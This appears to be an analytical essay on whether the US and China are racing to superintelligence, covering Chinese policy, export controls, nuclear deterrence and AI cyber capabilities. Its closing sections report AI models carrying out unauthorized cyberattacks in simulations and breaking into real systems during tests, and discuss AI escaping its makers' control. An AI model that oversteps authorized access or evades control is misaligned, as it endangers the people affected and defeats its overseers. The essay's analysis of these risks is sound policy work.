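China's official plans give little support to the idea of a race to superintelligence. According to Transformer, the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also has not gathered the country's computing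 power into one place, as a serious state project would probably require.

Spending supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, but Zhipu is a startup, and a giant like Alibaba can spend far more. Still, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centers with Chinese developers' emphasis on efficiency, adoption and physical machines. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says this approach suits a country with strong industry but fewer advanced chips. If a lack of chips explains China's restraint, that restraint might end once China has enough of them.

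Chinese AI companies are more ambitious than the state's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they could start an intelligence recursion without thinking of it as a race for world domination.

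The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further that month. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

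The essay shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party's own theorists, so we can no longer assume that Beijing is unaware of it. Qing Yuan also calls AI a strategic technology that is reshaping the international balance of power, which is a bigger claim than the comparison with electricity. But the essay doesn't call for getting there first or for slowing down. It condemns export controls and the treatment of AI as a weapon. It recommends that countries build trust through joint work on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, though a government that was secretly racing might publish the same essay.

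The public evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' cautious claim that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about secret military programs, or about what Beijing would do if an American company announced that it was close to building it.

### Decisions the framing may have changed

The race story is clearly popular. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and the China scholar Samm Sacks told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is known in Washington as the way to get it done. It is harder to show that the story has changed what governments do, because politicians often use popular arguments to defend things they already wanted.

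The best candidate for a policy shaped by this framing is the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes how early concern about the misuse of AI in general became concern that China might reach AGI first. Transformer also reports that belief in a decisive AGI advantage shaped the policy. But the government had more ordinary military reasons for the controls, and it imposed them before *Situational Awareness* or *Superintelligence Strategy* was published.

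Other cases are weaker. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some safety reporting. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, later said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had proved Trump right, but DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so it can hardly have been the reason. In California, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models.

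American chip sales are evidence against a consistent race policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was racing to build a superweapon would be unlikely to sell its rival the main thing it needed to build one. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as exporting American chips, models and data storage around the world, and Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Both administrations justified their chip policies as ways to win the race, though Biden's restricted sales and Trump's allowed them, so the race framing probably didn't settle either decision.

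Some evidence suggests the framing has made it harder to argue for restraint in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, an October 2026 commentary on the Chinese site Sina, Mei Yang read Trump's "super intelligence" label as a sign that America was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. But that is a reaction to the controls, and China would presumably resent losing access to chips whatever Americans said about superintelligence. China's Five-Year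 Plan came out eight months after the American plan and was still noncommittal about AGI, so any Chinese race the framing provoked had not yet appeared in official plans.

### Rivalry, verification and silence

Defenders of the national-security view can point out that the rivalry is older than the framing. In 2017, seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay, China announced that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies would also compete for customers even if nobody had called AI a "superweapon". Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States will want a general technological lead over China, but argue that it can pursue one without racing to superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts argues that many people may be building AI very fast even if going fast is not their best selfish move. Wrongly assuming that it is can lead people to give up on coordination before they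 have tried it.

A more serious objection is that states can't verify restraint, which would make it even easier for one to break out of a treaty, as Aschenbrenner fears. Katzke and Futerman answer with research on why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they learn other military secrets. This is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that both difficulties apply to AI in general, so attempts to control it would fail. But they think a superintelligence project would be easier to single out, because it would need enormous new data centers that satellites can see, and a country could keep its military's everyday AI in other buildings.

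Verification also doesn't have to be perfect in a trust dilemma. In the invented game, with the larger prize and *p* at 35%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. With Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs, that threshold falls to about 11%.

Their case for easy detection looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Amodei says the early stages of recursion are already under way inside ordinary AI companies, which use AI both to serve customers and to build its successors. An inspector would have to distinguish the two uses. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make control harder, and Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware. Verification may therefore work only for a while, which would make an early agreement more valuable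 than a late one.

States can cooperate in some ways without inspections. Rendall and colleagues note that no state gains from a rival losing control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Even planners who want an American advantage see a use for verification. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends that the United States build the technology to check possible agreements to keep its options open.

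The United States and China agreed on September 26, 2026, to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), three days before Trump signed the order renaming AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that mistrust about intentions and relative advantage could undermine such talks, and that neither country yet has mature institutions for governing frontier AI. So the race framing has not prevented negotiation, but the two countries have not yet reached an agreement that would test whether either will give anything up.

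The last reply is that keeping quiet about the military stakes would not remove them. If superintelligence would be decisive, generals in both countries will work that out for themselves, and a government that had avoided the subject would be less prepared. It would also be hard to warn people that AI could overpower humanity without telling them that it might overpower an enemy. Rendall and colleagues think officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against losing control.

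## Would superintelligence be decisive against a nuclear power?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued that the stakes of AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. In their view, even a state far ahead in AI could not impose much on a major nuclear rival if deterrence holds, but without it the leader could threaten and dominate everyone. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes Aschenbrenner as one of the few commentators to address the question explicitly, and is unsure whether he is right.

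The political scientist James Fearon argues against the view that superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's people. Nuclear missiles can reach the enemy's cities regardless of who is winning on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so a country that is losing on the ground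 can still raise its bid.

So the winner of an AI race would need more than a richer economy and better tanks. It would have to turn its research into weapons, use them to disarm its rival before the rival caught up, and keep control of its AI throughout.

### From research to fielded weapons

Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories that build more robots, until whoever leads in AI can make billions of drones, as well as thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also thinks the first superintelligences might be decisive on their own, before anyone deploys them widely, because hacking needs no new factories. In that case, a lead of a few months could determine the outcome.

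Fearon thinks there will almost always be a lag between an idea and its use. If an AI worked out how to make drone swarms far more effective, people would still have to build the factories, design the production process and settle many small policy questions. The armed forces would then have to work out how to fight with the swarms, which would take thousands more decisions by people who want different things and don't share everything they know. More intelligence would not resolve those disagreements. He expects the largest military gains to go to whichever country uses AI to make its defense industry radically more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

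Robots could remove some of these obstacles, and simulation could replace some tests. But existing industry has to build the first robot factories, and an admiral would want to see a new ocean sensor work at sea before risking the country's survival on it.

A delay that both sides face does not close the gap between them. If a weapon takes three years to field and China is a year behind, the United States still gets it a year before China. But the delay gives China warning, because construction on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would be hard to hide. China would need only a countermeasure, which might be much simpler than the weapon.

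### Disarming a nuclear rival

Submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensor networks and analysis could locate even the quietest of today's submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues include this "transparent ocean" in their list of superweapons. Fearon replies that an attacker would have to find and destroy all the submarines at about the same time, along with the launchers and bombers on land. He also passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy antisubmarine forces. The submarines would be better protected but less well hidden, because a lake is much easier to search than an ocean. The move would also take years, since no submarine can sail to Lake Baikal.

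To destroy all of a country's mobile land-based launchers, an attacker would need a near-perfect success rate against each one. Suppose a country has 60 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5% (0.95^60). To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.8% per launcher.

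| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, independently | 3 | about 5% |
| 99.8%, independently | about 0.1 | about 90% |
| 95%, all or nothing | 3 | 95% |

The last row shows the case that should worry a defender, in which the attacker relies on one new sensing method that reveals either every launcher or none. The launchers' outcomes are then no longer independent. Each launcher still has a 5% chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors is still three, but there is now a 95% chance that none survives and a 5% chance that all 60 do. A breakthrough in sensing could therefore mean that having many launchers no longer makes it likely that some survive.

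Fearon answers first that decoys and other deceptions, probably designed with AI, would make the search harder. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any computer. Second, Fearon doubts that an attacker could know its odds of success, because a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it against a real enemy. This second argument is weaker when applied to finding weapons than to destroying them. A country could secretly track its rival's submarines for years and check its predictions whenever one returned to port, but it could not test whether all its missiles would then arrive on time.

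Missile defense would have to stop any missiles that survived. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. In the launcher example, if each of the 60 launchers carries one missile and missile defense stops 90% of the surviving missiles, the chance that nothing gets through rises from about 5% to about 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city.

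Fearon considers a near-perfect shield even less likely than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects to track. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons some other way. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, partly because it worried about American missile defense.

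An attacker might instead target the command systems that transmit the order to fire. Aschenbrenner imagines tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within, or a way to deactivate the weapons remotely. Fearon proposes isolating command systems from other networks more rigorously and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also expects the damage from a cyberattack on them to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. He says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, though he is not sure nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

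Fearon's broader complaint is that people cannot have a useful discussion about policy if they may credit superintelligence with any power that physics allows. He calls this "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

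Fearon concludes that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution, but his arguments support a slightly weaker claim, that an attacker could not be confident of success. That is probably enough to deter a cautious government, because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs most things it could hope to win. But the countermeasures he describes need money, factories and political decisions, so the defender would face the same kinds of delay as the attacker. A country whose rival was improving ten times as fast might know exactly what to build and still not finish in time. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also attributes the danger to a gap in AI between the two sides.

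Deterrence could also fail because of what leaders believe. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that beliefs about AI will matter more for stability than its real capabilities. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

### Cyberattacks and broken codes

The evidence is better for subnuclear dominance (the lesser advantage that leaves nuclear deterrents working), especially for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". Early in 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, a task AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

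By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security controls, and the designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's security design had been reviewed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker could afford to try the same attack on many networks.

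A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network while they worked. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks. The test is therefore a poor guide to what the public can do with the models, but a fairly good guide to what a state could do, because a government with its own model could switch off the safeguards too.

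Zero Energy was also a simulation of one company's network. The cyberweapon on Hendrycks and colleagues' list would suddenly destroy a whole country's critical infrastructure. That would require breaking into many different systems, staying hidden from people looking for intruders, and doing damage that engineers cannot quickly repair. The test provides no evidence about the last two, and it used a company network, which differs from an isolated nuclear command system.

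Results on real products are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at the first three levels. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

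Attacks outside the laboratory have been cruder. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the UK's cyber agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This may be better evidence about criminals than about states, which have reasons to save their best methods for a war.

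Fearon himself takes the cyber case seriously. He thinks a side that could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and targeting would gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while. If both sides had the same AI, war might become slightly less likely, because neither could be sure its own equipment would work.

AI research has also produced a discovery with obvious value to spies. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that "American SI companies" had found weaknesses affecting some of the cryptography now in use. "SI" is the government's new name for AI in general. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI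 Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

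A government that learned of such a flaw first and kept quiet could perhaps read its rivals' secrets until they changed their codes. The US government instead issued a public warning and urged everyone to switch, which gives up much of that advantage. Some of it may remain because switching is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems until the first half of 2027.

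The episode also makes strong encryption, part of Fearon's plan for protecting nuclear command links, look less dependable than it did when he wrote. His printed tables are less vulnerable, because a truly random code that is kept secret and used only once contains no mathematical pattern for an AI to find.

### Would a lead last?

Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run, give a rough idea of how far China is behind, since many of the best ones are Chinese. In 2026 AISI found that they trailed the leading closed models by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and about seven months on cyber ranges, according to The Decoder. In 2025 AISI had put the gap at 6 to 10 months. This measure is imperfect because companies in both countries may have stronger models they have not released. AISI also warns that open models may not match the more recent jumps in cyber ability.

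Those jumps make a short lead look more valuable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and its successors completed it every time, so being slightly behind can mean being unable to do a particular task at all. But a lead of four to seven months is short compared with the years it would take to field a new sensor network or missile shield. For most weapons, such a lead would matter only if an intelligence recursion lengthened it, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' calculation in which one year becomes ten.

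China is further behind in computing power. The United States has about ten times as much, by one estimate. *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes China's deficit to export controls. It also describes how Chinese developers try to get around the controls through "adversarial distillation", gaining unauthorized access to American models and extracting their abilities.

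Distillation can keep a follower close, but it requires access to the model. If American companies kept their best systems to themselves during a recursion, China would have to steal them. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that America's algorithmic secrets might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If so, stealing them could make up for a tenfold deficit in chips when training a model.

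Stealing a model would not erase the leader's advantage in running it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, China could run about a tenth as many copies. If the leader's AI researchers matched a million people, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, China's would match 100,000. That is still an enormous research staff, and China might need it only to design decoys and fix its own software. Such a theft would probably rule out a strategic monopoly, though the leader might keep a large advantage in the economy and in conventional war.

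In *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. The superweapon claim tends to leave out the possibility of losing power, which could happen even to the country that built AGI first if its AI did not obey it.

### Would the winner control it?

The owner of a nuclear bomb may misuse it or have an accident with it, but the bomb has no aims of its own. Current AI systems sometimes pursue plans that their owners never approved. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat Zero Energy, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Martin reported that models from four companies, including OpenAI and Google, had got into real computer systems during security tests that summer.

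These models are not superintelligent, and their failures do not prove that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A careful government could also keep the AI away from weapons and networks, use it only to produce designs, and have people check each design before anyone built it. But checking takes time, and the designs most likely to overturn the nuclear balance would probably be the hardest for people to understand. A government in a close race would be tempted to skip the checks.

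Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument that deterrence is durable covers only AI that a state controls. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters governments because they have cities and people to lose. An AI that had escaped its makers' control might not care about either, and a country it attacked might not know where to retaliate.
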